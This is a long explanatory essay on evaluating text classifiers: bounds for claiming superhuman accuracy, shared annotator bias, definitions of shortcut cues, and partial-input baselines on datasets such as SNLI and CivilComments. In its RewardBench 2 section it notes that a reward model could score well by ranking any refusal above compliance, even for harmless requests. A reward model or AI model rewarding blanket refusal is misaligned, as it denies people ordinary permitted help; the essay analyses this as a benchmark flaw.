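*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) describes a way to show that a model gives the true label more often than people do, even when nobody can observe the true label. The method is to calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the model must be more accurate.

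To get the limit for people, let pᵢ be the probability that annotator i gives the true label, and Aᵢⱼ the share of items on which annotators i and j agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so Aᵢⱼ is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues also assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. This is plausible, since people tend to find the same items easy. It follows that

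Aᵢⱼ ≥ pᵢ × pⱼ

Averaging both sides over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the annotators' average accuracy, which gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average must include each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, so the limit is loose when there are few annotators. For three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the average agreement is 0.787 and the limit is 88.7%. Xu and colleagues therefore mostly use a version without the self-comparisons, which gives 82.5% here.

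The tighter limit does not always hold for small groups. If one of two annotators is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree on 50% of items, which gives a limit of 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%.

The model's lower limit is its agreement with the annotators' combined label, which is usually a majority vote. Where the vote is right, agreeing with it means being right. Where the vote is wrong, Xu and colleagues assume that the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. The model then gains at least as many correct answers by departing from a wrong vote as it gains matches by repeating it, so

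model's agreement with the vote ≤ model's accuracy

Both figures come from a limited number of items, so Xu and colleagues add a confidence score. They suppose that the squared human limit is too low by one amount and the model's figure is too high by another, and they choose the two amounts to add up to the model's lead. With N items, the chance of an error larger than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). The score is 1 minus the sum of this bound for the two amounts.

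They applied this to published results on two well-known datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, with either two or five grades of sentiment. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models are old, but the method would work the same way with new ones:

| Dataset | Items | People, guaranteed limit | People, tighter limit | Best model, at least | Confidence with the tighter limit |
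|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five grades | 2,210 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | no lead |
| SST, two grades | 1,821 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

Only the SNLI result looks secure, and only under the tighter limit. With the guaranteed limit, the same formula gives a confidence of about 0.7 for SNLI and none for SST. The confidence scores also account only for chance in which items were sampled. They are not the probability that the model is better than people, because they take both assumptions as given.

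Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured objects. Ten annotators named the most common colour or shape in 100 pictures for each task, and counting the objects gave the true answer. On shapes, annotators were right 54.2% of the time on average, and 58.6% when another annotator was right, as the first assumption requires. When the annotators' vote was wrong, a weak model gave the true shape 57.9% of the time and a strong one 89.5%. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 17 out of 19 pictures, so they are rough estimates.

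The models in this test were object detectors trained on separate computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they could not learn the annotators' mistakes. A toxicity classifier learns from people's labels, including any mistakes that most annotators make.

### When the annotators share a bias

Suppose five annotators label comments as toxic or not toxic. On 85% of the comments, each annotator gives the true label with probability 0.93. The other 15% are friendly insults between members of a group that none of the annotators belongs to. The annotators tend to take these literally, so each gives the true label with probability only 0.2. A model learns to give the label that most annotators would be expected to choose.

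The majority of five is right on 99.7% of the ordinary comments and wrong on 94.2% of the friendly insults. The model therefore agrees with the actual majority on

0.85 × 0.997 + 0.15 × 0.942 = 0.989

or about 99% of comments. But it is wrong about every friendly insult, so its accuracy is only 85%. The method of Xu and colleagues would put it at 98.9% or higher. Their assumption about the model fails here because the model repeats the majority's error every time.

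No calculation on these labels could reveal the problem. If the annotators were instead right about the friendly insults with probability 0.8, their labels would show exactly the same pattern:

| | Annotators mostly right about the friendly insults | Annotators mostly wrong about them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Model's agreement with the majority | 98.9% | 98.9% |
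| Average annotator's true accuracy | 91% | 82% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 85% |

In both cases the model is better than the average annotator. With the bias, it gains six points by avoiding the annotators' mistakes on ordinary comments and loses three on friendly insults, which they occasionally label correctly and it never does. The method would correctly rank the model above people, but its estimate of the model's accuracy would be badly wrong.

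With a larger bias, even the verdict is wrong. Suppose the annotators are right with probability 0.97 on 70% of the comments and 0.3 on the remaining 30%. The guaranteed limit puts their average accuracy at no more than 93.1%, and the model agrees with the majority on 95.1%, so the model appears to be more accurate than the annotators. But its true accuracy is 70%, while the annotators' is 77%. More comments would only increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

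Shared errors can be common in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models in the vote could explain part of that shortfall. These were also models rather than people, but a shared misconception affects a vote in the same way whoever holds it.

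A bias that only the annotators have creates the opposite problem by making a better model look worse. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who, when they made an error, chose the same wrong label half the time. This mild bias affected which wrong label they chose but not how often they were wrong. All the models that were better than the annotators passed the AltRA-Test when they shared the bias, compared with 91% when they did not.

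Agreement therefore has two possible explanations, and some newer methods estimate the probability of each. *JABER* (2026), a procedure for checking labels made by people and language models, tracks both the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels where possible to check their assumptions. In the example with the friendly insults, a random sample of 100 comments with true labels would include about 15 that the annotators mostly got wrong, enough to expose the problem. Where a contested label has no single true answer, as may be the case for toxicity, true labels can't be collected and the bounds don't measure anything.

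Even if the annotators share no bias, the bounds can't rule out artefacts. They are calculated only from labels, so they are the same whether the model recognised an insult or the word "referee". A model can also average out noise in the labels by learning an accidental cue, so it may be right more often than people, but only within that dataset. The method gave its most confident result on SNLI, where a model can often guess the label from only one of the two sentences.

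## Which cues are shortcuts, and how they get into a dataset

The word "terrible" helps to predict that a film review is negative. "Not" helps to predict that the second sentence of an inference pair contradicts the first, and a group's name helps to predict that annotators called a comment toxic. Few people would object to a model using "terrible", and many would object to it using the group's name, but it is harder to say whether a model should use "not". A test can show that a model uses one of these cues, but it can't show that the cue is a shortcut until somebody decides which cues belong to the task.

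The strength of a cue's correlation with a label doesn't settle whether the cue is a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest surface patterns in several datasets, each of which a line of code could check, and kept those whose link with a label reappeared in held-out data. One pattern in film reviews was whether the text contained "bad", "worst" or "terrible", not counting phrases like "not bad". Their percentages imply that, in a sample of 750 negative and 750 positive reviews, 365 of the negative and 122 of the positive ones would contain one of these words, which gives an odds ratio of 4.9. Negation words in the second sentence of an inference pair had an odds ratio of only 2.9 for contradiction.

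Ranking words by their link to the label would also be a poor guide to shortcuts in toxicity data. In CivilComments, a large collection of online comments, the ten single words most strongly linked to the toxic label were all insults. Names of racial, religious and other groups appeared only when Ravuru and Srivastava searched for broader patterns, and six of the ten patterns they found included them.

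### Rules that fail when conditions change

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues gathered many cases of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a rule that works on ordinary test items, which resemble the training data, but fails under different conditions. This definition fits the practical worry that a model with a high score may not work elsewhere.

Some links between words and labels are much more likely to break than others. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) takes the sentence "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who think "amazing" is a criticism. How often people praise a particular thing varies from place to place, but the meanings of words are fairly stable, so by this reasoning "terrible" is a safe cue.

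The word "not" is a less reliable cue. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in sentence pairs written by crowd workers, but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Similarly, a group's name will be associated with toxicity on a site where its members are attacked, and much less so on a forum they run.

Choosing the new conditions is difficult. Almost any rule fails somewhere, and even the word "terrible" would mislead a model on a site full of sarcastic reviews. A bad rule, such as calling every swear word toxic, may also work equally well on ten forums with similar habits. And a lower score on new data may only mean that the new labels follow a different convention.

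### Words that predict the label alone

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a criterion that needs only the dataset itself. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

They reason that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. If the word predicts the label, it does so because of how people tend to write film reviews, and a model can use that pattern without understanding the sentence.

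To find the words that break the rule, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. In the sample of film reviews above, 487 contain "bad", "worst" or "terrible" and 75% of those are negative. If we treat the three words as one cue, z is about 11, far beyond anything that chance would produce.

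The statistic depends on both how strongly a word is linked to a label and how often the word appears. SNLI, the dataset of inference pairs, has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose one word appears in nine pairs, all of them contradictions, and another appears in 900 pairs, of which 40% are contradictions. Both have a z of 4.2. Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words at once, so they need a strict threshold of about 5, which neither word reaches. If the second word appeared in 9,000 pairs at the same 40%, its z would be 13.4. The test therefore picks out very common words that lean only slightly towards one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the strongest links with the neutral label.

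Collecting more data makes such links more visible without making them any weaker. Suppose the people who build a dataset start from a source where "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. When they see it in a negative review, it strikes them as odd, and they discard the review with probability r. For every positive review with the word, they keep 1 − r negative ones, so the positive share is

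1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2 this is 55.6%, however many reviews they collect. If the word appears 100 times, z is 1.1 and nobody would notice, but z rises to 11.1 if it appears 10,000 times.

Gardner and colleagues accept that a model should use the word "amazing" if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but they object if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The claim that a classifier judges sentiment better than people falls somewhere between these two goals, so the criterion is hard to apply to it.

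Eisenstein's more basic objection is that words can predict labels without any bias in the data. Suppose writers say that a pizza "is" or "isn't" "delicious" or "disappointing", that praise and complaints are equally common, and that 10% of each use "isn't". Then 90% of the praise uses "is delicious" and 10% of the complaints use "isn't delicious", so 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, even though nobody discarded any sentences. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the label, writers would have to use "isn't" in exactly half of their praise and half of their complaints.

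Even in that perfectly balanced dataset, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of every sentence. So under the single-word criterion, a word that a competent reader needs can count as a shortcut in one dataset but not in another where it matters just as much. Eisenstein concludes that a link between a word and the label is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. Somebody who knows the task still has to decide whether the word could change without changing the label.

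### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, build a criterion on exactly that kind of change. Turning "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food" should not alter a model's estimate of how much the reviewer liked the meal. More generally, let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

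f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

An editor can write some of these alternative texts, but an ordinary dataset contains only the texts that people wrote. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. Showing these patterns doesn't prove that a model is invariant, and which patterns it must show depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label.

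Suppose that 30% of posts about customers are labelled "anger", compared with 10% of other posts, and that the topic should not affect the prediction. If the label records the writer's mood, which shaped the text, an invariant model should predict "anger" at the same rate for both topics among angry posts, and at the same rate for both topics among posts that are not angry. If the label records how readers react to the text, and a hidden common cause links it to the topic, an invariant model should predict "anger" at the same rate for all posts about customers as for all other posts. A model that always predicts the official label passes the first check and fails the second. Anyone running such a check on an emotion dataset therefore first has to know whether its labels describe the writer or the reader.

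The definition also doesn't specify what Z should be. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts have to judge which links are spurious for each application. Their criterion makes that judgement precise enough to test but can't replace it.

Requiring a model to be invariant to "not" would be a mistake. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum and the second is "The differential will not grow". The second sentence contradicts the first only because of "not", so a good model has to respond to the word. The paper separates two properties of a cue. Its necessity is the probability that the label changes if we remove or replace the cue, and its sufficiency is the probability that the label appears if we add the cue to a text with a different label. A director's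 name in a film review is low on both. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but far from sufficient.

We should therefore check whether a model answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, whatever else the pair contains. That is a shortcut, though relying on "not" is no fault in itself. Joshi and colleagues admit that their strict definition, which calls a cue spurious unless it is sufficient in every context, arguably makes every cue in language spurious. "Terrible", for example, would count as spurious because of phrases like "not terrible".

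| Cue | Does the link hold under new conditions? | Does the cue predict the label alone? | Should the prediction stay the same if the cue changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" in a film review | Mostly | Yes | No, since "wonderful" would reverse the meaning |
| "Not" in an inference pair | Often not | Yes | No, but the word should not decide the answer alone |
| A group's name in a comment | Often not | Yes, in CivilComments | It depends on the definition of toxicity |

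The single-word criterion gives the same result for all three cues, so it is better for finding possible shortcuts than for deciding which cues are shortcuts. A reasonable procedure is to use the z-statistic to list the words that predict the label, then check whether changing each word would change a competent reader's label. If the label would stay the same, a model that relies on the word is using a shortcut. Otherwise, the model may use the word but should not treat it as sufficient to determine the label.

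### When people define the label differently

That procedure needs somebody to judge whether the change would alter the correct label, and people disagree about this when the label is contested. One team might define toxicity as hostility that drives people out of a discussion, and another as an attack on people for their religion, race or sexuality. Replacing "Catholics" with "landlords" in the comment "I can't stand Catholics" may leave it equally toxic under the first definition, in which case a model that changes its answer is using a shortcut. Under the second definition only the original is toxic, so the model should change its answer.

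Another pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found in CivilComments was frequent use of "you". This is reasonable evidence that a commenter is attacking another commenter, but it has little to do with attacks on a religion. Two researchers who define the label in these different ways could disagree about whether the cue is a shortcut, and would then reach different conclusions about the same model.

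A cue can also be partly right under a single definition. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained models to rely less on a list of patterns that included many group names. For one retraining method, they compared the results with those for three simpler lists of cues. For all eight groups they tracked, the models became more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned the group, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. They think the retraining weakened the link between group names and toxicity, so the models flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake matters more, which can't be determined from the data.

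Majority voting hides annotators' disagreements over what the label means. If three of five annotators count blasphemy as toxic, words for sacred things will predict the official label, even though the other two consider those words irrelevant. If researchers write down the definition before testing a model, and list which cues it includes, which it excludes and which are still in dispute, they may be less tempted to decide after seeing the results that whatever the model uses was part of the task all along.

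### Habits of the people who write the items

For many datasets, researchers pay people to write the items as well as label them. A worker asked to contradict a sentence can simply negate it, and Joshi and colleagues point out that crowd workers tend to do this. In MNLI, another dataset of inference pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found negation words in the second sentence of 32% of the contradictions. Of all the pairs with such a word, 53% were contradictions, compared with the 33% expected if negation were unrelated to the label.

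The length of the second sentence also helped predict the label. When it was more than one and a half times as long as the first, the pair was neutral 60% of the time. A likely reason is that adding a new detail is an easy way to write a sentence that neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

A few workers often write a large share of a dataset, so a model can also learn to recognise individual writers. If one worker writes mostly contradictions and often uses a particular phrase, that phrase becomes a cue for contradiction. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found in 2019 that models often did worse on items by writers who were absent from the training data. A random split into training and test items hides the problem because both sets contain items by every prolific writer. Reserving all the items by some writers for the test set would expose it.

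### Topics and dialects

Most online comments are not abusive, so researchers who want examples of abuse often search for them with keywords. The resulting datasets overrepresent the topics associated with those keywords. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that "football" and "commentator" predicted abuse in one well-known set of abusive tweets, because the searches had returned many sexist posts about women in sport.

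A rule about which items to include can have the same effect without any keywords. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then horror is correlated with high ratings in the dataset, even if the average horror film is no better than the average romantic comedy. A model that learned this correlation would do badly on the horror films that the rule left out.

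Annotators' reactions to a text can also create an artefact. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators of several abusive-language datasets tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its dialect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the posts in each of two dialects are toxic under the definition. Annotators recognise all of these, but they also misread 5% of the harmless posts in dialect A and 20% of those in dialect B as toxic. The share of posts labelled toxic is then 14.5% for dialect A and 28% for dialect B, an odds ratio of 2.3 for dialect B relative to A. A model that uses dialect as a cue gains points, because the test labels contain the same misreadings as the training labels. A new annotator who knows dialect B well loses points for correctly labelling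 the misread posts as harmless.

Balancing the topics or collecting more posts would not remove the dialect artefact, because it is in the labels. Only new labels from people who understand the dialect can do that. A better sample can remove the artefact from keyword searches, which comes from the choice of texts.

### Emotions assigned by hashtag

El Assadi and colleagues found a model 30 points ahead of people on a dataset whose labels come from a rule. In that dataset, Saravia and colleagues treated the hashtag at the end of each tweet as the correct emotion. They realised that a model could simply read the hashtag, so they replaced every hashtag with the same placeholder. Saravia, Liu and Chen (2018) had taken the same precaution in *DeepEmo*, an earlier study with the same kind of data.

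The placeholder hides the hashtag but leaves the words that tend to appear with it. People who end a tweet with #fun are probably often writing about a party or concert, so "concert" may predict joy even in a tweet that complains about the sound.

The words after "I feel" may also leak the label. Somebody who ends a tweet with #strange may well have started it with "I feel strange", and removing the hashtag leaves that phrase in place. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to check by grouping the posts by the word that follows "I feel" and counting how often each word goes with a single label.

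The emotions also differed widely in frequency. Saravia and colleagues report 214,454 tweets for sadness, 102,289 for anger and 3,975 for anticipation. A model trained on the whole collection can learn to guess sadness when a text is unclear. An annotator who has only a list of emotions can't know this, and will score lower by guessing more evenly.

*CARER*, the dataset's source paper, lists eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a CARER dataset with six: anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. It says the noisy labels came from distant supervision, the usual name for labelling by a rule instead of by hand, so hashtags very probably set the labels in this version too. But "love" is not among the original eight emotions, so the original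 list doesn't show which hashtags counted as love.

### Set phrases in preference data

Developers train chatbots to give better answers by using reward models, which score the answers. People often disagree about which answer is better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six subject areas. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right answer the highest score.

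Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid subjective preferences in RewardBench 2, so they used a different method in each area to decide which answers were right, rather than a vote on which answer people liked. Ravuru and Srivastava nonetheless call it a human preference benchmark. They searched each area for surface patterns that go with right or wrong answers.

They ran no reward model on these patterns, so their figures describe the data, not any model's behaviour. A pattern that is strongly associated with a label in the data may not affect a model's output. In their work on inference pairs, they also edited cues out of the texts to see whether a trained model's output changed. Removing the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no reliable effect on either of the two models, although they had only 27 edited pairs to test it with.

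In the safety area, the right answer is always the one that does not comply. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer begins with an apology. GPT-4o used written rubrics to judge whether answers complied, and the researchers checked every item by hand. A reward model that ranked any refusal above any compliant answer would do extremely well in this area, even if it did the same when the request was harmless.

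Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so the odds ratios for those phrases are large. The odds ratio for being in the right answer was 25.5 for apologetic words such as "sorry" and 161 for a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information.

Both figures come from few answers. Every answer with the combination that gave 161 was right, which would make the odds ratio infinite, so the figure must include a correction for a count of zero. Ravuru and Srivastava normally hold back 30% of the data for checking. If they did so here and used a common correction, adding a half to each count, then 161 corresponds to 22 right answers and no wrong ones, and 25.5 to about eight right answers and one wrong one.

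These phrases are also not all artefacts in the same sense. The safety area rewards refusing, so a refusal phrase is relevant to the label, more like "terrible" in a film review than "football" in a set of abusive tweets. The apology is incidental, because a refusal without "sorry" would be just as correct.

The method for producing the answers can also leave traces. In the area called Focus, the wrong answers are replies to slightly altered versions of the prompt. Answers of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.4 for being wrong, perhaps because the altered prompts led to longer replies. In the area on factual accuracy, two language models judged which answers were accurate, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items they disagreed on. Answers with section headings had an odds ratio of 2.8 for being right. This could be because careful answers tend to have headings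 or because both judges favoured answers with headings.

The strangest phrase is in the mathematics area, where "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. Of the answers containing it, 86% were right, compared with the 25% expected when one answer in four is right. Nothing in the labelling procedure depends on wording. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models and took the most common result for each problem as the correct one. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also graded the answers against that result, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.

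The published figures are consistent with 14 answers containing the phrase, 12 of them right. For the shorter "step by step", the odds ratio was 3.75 and 50% of the answers were right, which fits 15 right and 15 wrong. If these reconstructions are correct, 16 answers contained "step by step" without the longer phrase and only three of those were right, so the longer phrase accounts for the whole link between "step by step" and right answers. It may be the usual opening of one of the stronger models, in which case a reward model could use it to identify which model wrote the answer, much as a crowd worker's favourite phrase identifies the worker.

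The area on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", provides some support for this. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their quality would be similar, and used programs to check which answer followed the instruction. A model's favourite phrases therefore could not be a cue to the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 patterns in this area and found no significant link. The area's size is unlikely to explain the difference, since it has 160 prompts and the mathematics area has 183. But their search finds only patterns that a line of code can express, so it would miss a difference in tone or style.

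## Testing with part of the input or with a simple model

A search for suspicious patterns finds only those that a person or program checks for. To detect cues without listing them first, researchers can use a partial-input baseline: they remove the part of each item that the task requires, train a model on the rest, and measure how much of the original score remains. If a model can predict that one sentence contradicts another when it is given only one of them, that sentence must contain a cue, even if nobody knows what the cue is. The test needs no new labels, and a simple model trains in seconds or minutes.

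### Choosing what to withhold

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which the researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and scores it on the reduced test items. Training a new model is important, since one trained on whole items may do badly on partial items only because its training included none. Its low score would then make the dataset look freer of artefacts than it is.

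The withheld part should be something that a person would need to do the task. This is easy to choose when an item is a pair of sentences. Most contested labels apply to a single text, where there are several options:

| What the baseline gets | What is missing | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of a pair | How the two sentences relate | That sentence contains traces of its label |
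| Word counts | Word order | Vocabulary alone nearly settles the label |
| Topic words, such as "customers" or "concert" | Words for feelings or insults | The labels follow the subject matter |
| Metadata, such as length, source or position | The text itself | The way people built or labelled the dataset gives the label away |

A bag-of-words model uses only word counts, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Its success on contested labels is hard to interpret, because words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a negative review. In that case, a high score shows only that the dataset rarely requires more than vocabulary. Tests that use topic words or metadata give clearer results, because a topic such as customers isn't part of any sensible definition of anger.

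The test also fails if the remaining text implies the missing part. *Stanceformer* (2024) tests models that classify tweets as for or against a target such as atheism. Hiding the target lowered the scores of two models by only 1.6% and 1.2%, and the paper concludes that one of them makes little use of the target. But a person could often work out the hidden target from the tweet. For example, one of the paper's tweets contains the hashtag #readyforhillary.

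The baseline's score needs comparing with three others. Always giving the most common label shows what a model can score without any input, and the full model's lead over the baseline shows how much the withheld part adds. The annotators' score matters most when the claim is that a model beats people. On the emotion dataset with hashtag labels, people matched 45.8% of the official labels. If a baseline given only topic words matched more than that, a model could beat the annotators without seeing any words that express feelings, so beating them would no longer be evidence that a model recognises emotions.

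### Guessing from one sentence

The best-known use of this test was on SNLI, the dataset of inference pairs on which models most clearly seemed to outscore the average annotator. To create it, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked them to write three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

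In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and of pairs of neighbouring words. It predicted the official label for 67.0% of the SNLI test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

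The telltale words suggest that the workers found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "nobody" contradicts any caption that mentions a person. To write something that had to be true, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For something that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective such as "tall". The instructions may have encouraged this. They included an example in which two dogs running through a field became "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment.

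Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, made the same discovery independently and tested ten datasets. Their baseline scored 69.0% on SNLI, where all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". The baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also found words that give away the label in inference pairs written by language models.

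The reasons a baseline scores well can differ between datasets. One of the ten contains hypotheses such as "Mr. Falls was sentient", and the baseline scored 86.6% on it, while the best published model scored 80.6% with the full input. The baseline had apparently learned that people are sentient and campaigns are not, which is real knowledge about the world. In another dataset, a program had created hypotheses by swapping words, and the cue was probably bad grammar. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the baseline correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. Somebody has to read the items to tell whether a high score comes from knowledge or artefacts.

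### The share of the gain

A common way to summarise such a result is to calculate how much of the full model's gain over the most common label the baseline recovers:

share = (baseline − most common label) / (full model − most common label)

The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 86.5%, so the share is

(67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3) = 32.7 / 52.2 = 0.63

The formula uses only total scores, which don't show how a model reached any particular answer, so a share of 63% doesn't mean that the full model made 63% of its decisions by shortcut. One model might compare the two sentences every time, while another might answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "nobody" or "sleeping" and compare the sentences only when it finds neither word. If both score 86.5%, the share is 63% for both, although the first never uses a shortcut.

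Comparing a simple model's score with a stronger model's doesn't show whether the two were right about the same items. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested models on finding the point where an AI agent's work went wrong. In one benchmark, GPT-4.1 was given the agent's record up to the current turn, while a word-count model was given only the current turn. Each found the faulty turn in 82 of 163 cases, so the word-count model reached 100% of GPT-4.1's score. But both were right on only 36 cases. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 cases that the word-count model got wrong, more than half of its correct answers.

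Comparing the models item by item is therefore more informative. Gururangan and colleagues called the SNLI items that their baseline got right "easy" and the others "hard". The full model scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They took drops like this as evidence that models rely heavily on artefacts. That may be partly true, but the hard items probably also include more than their share of unusual sentences and wrong official labels, which would lower any model's score. It would help to know how annotators score on the same two groups. If they also did 20 points worse on the hard items, the drop would be weak evidence that the model relies on artefacts.

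### A model that nearly matched people on arguments

A baseline can come closer to explaining a whole score when each item has only two possible answers. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In their example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

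BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77.0% in the best of 20 training runs, while people with no training in the task averaged 79.8%. Yet BERT still reached 71.2% when it was given only the two warrants, even though neither is right or wrong without the argument. One cue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and picking that warrant was right 61% of the time.

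Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the other parts. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim raised it by about two. This sum is not very convincing because it uses only the best scores from many runs. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added. "Not" can't account for much of the test score. On the test items alone, it pointed to the right warrant only 52% of the time, so other words must have helped.

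Their next experiment is much stronger evidence. They added a copy of every item with the claim reversed, so that the other warrant became correct. Every word in the warrants now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, so any model that used only the warrants had to score 50%. BERT's best score fell to 53.3%, with a median of 50.5%. BERT had earlier scored within three points of people, despite having almost no ability to follow the arguments. But it was still trained on the original items, so it might have learned the task from better data.

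### A weak baseline does not clear a dataset

Even if the baseline had scored 50% at the start, Niven and Kao could not have concluded that the dataset was free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues show why with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together identify the label, but each word on its own appears equally often with all three labels. A baseline that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing from its code word, while a full model can use both words to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

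They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points are about 15% of the items the first model got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". The model given the noun correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children facing a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling. The model was still guessing, though arguably reasonably for photographs, and no test with the hypothesis alone would have found this.

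The baseline may also fail to learn a shortcut that is present in its input. On SICK, another of the ten inference datasets, the model that Poliak and colleagues trained was exactly as accurate as always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found that negation and the number of words the two sentences share are highly predictive of SICK's labels. The model saw only one sentence, so it couldn't count shared words, but it could have used negation and apparently didn't. It therefore makes sense to try several ways of reducing the input, and more than one kind of model, before concluding that a dataset has no obvious shortcuts.

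### A strong baseline does not convict the full model

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue instead that a model given half the input must rely on whatever cues are left, but may do the task properly when given all of it. They tested whether this was true of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that scored 91% on SNLI when given both sentences and 70% when given only one.

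Two researchers took 300 SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox through a green field, and in the new one they were in the Sahara. One researcher rewrote the premises, and the other labelled the new pairs without knowing the intended answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78.

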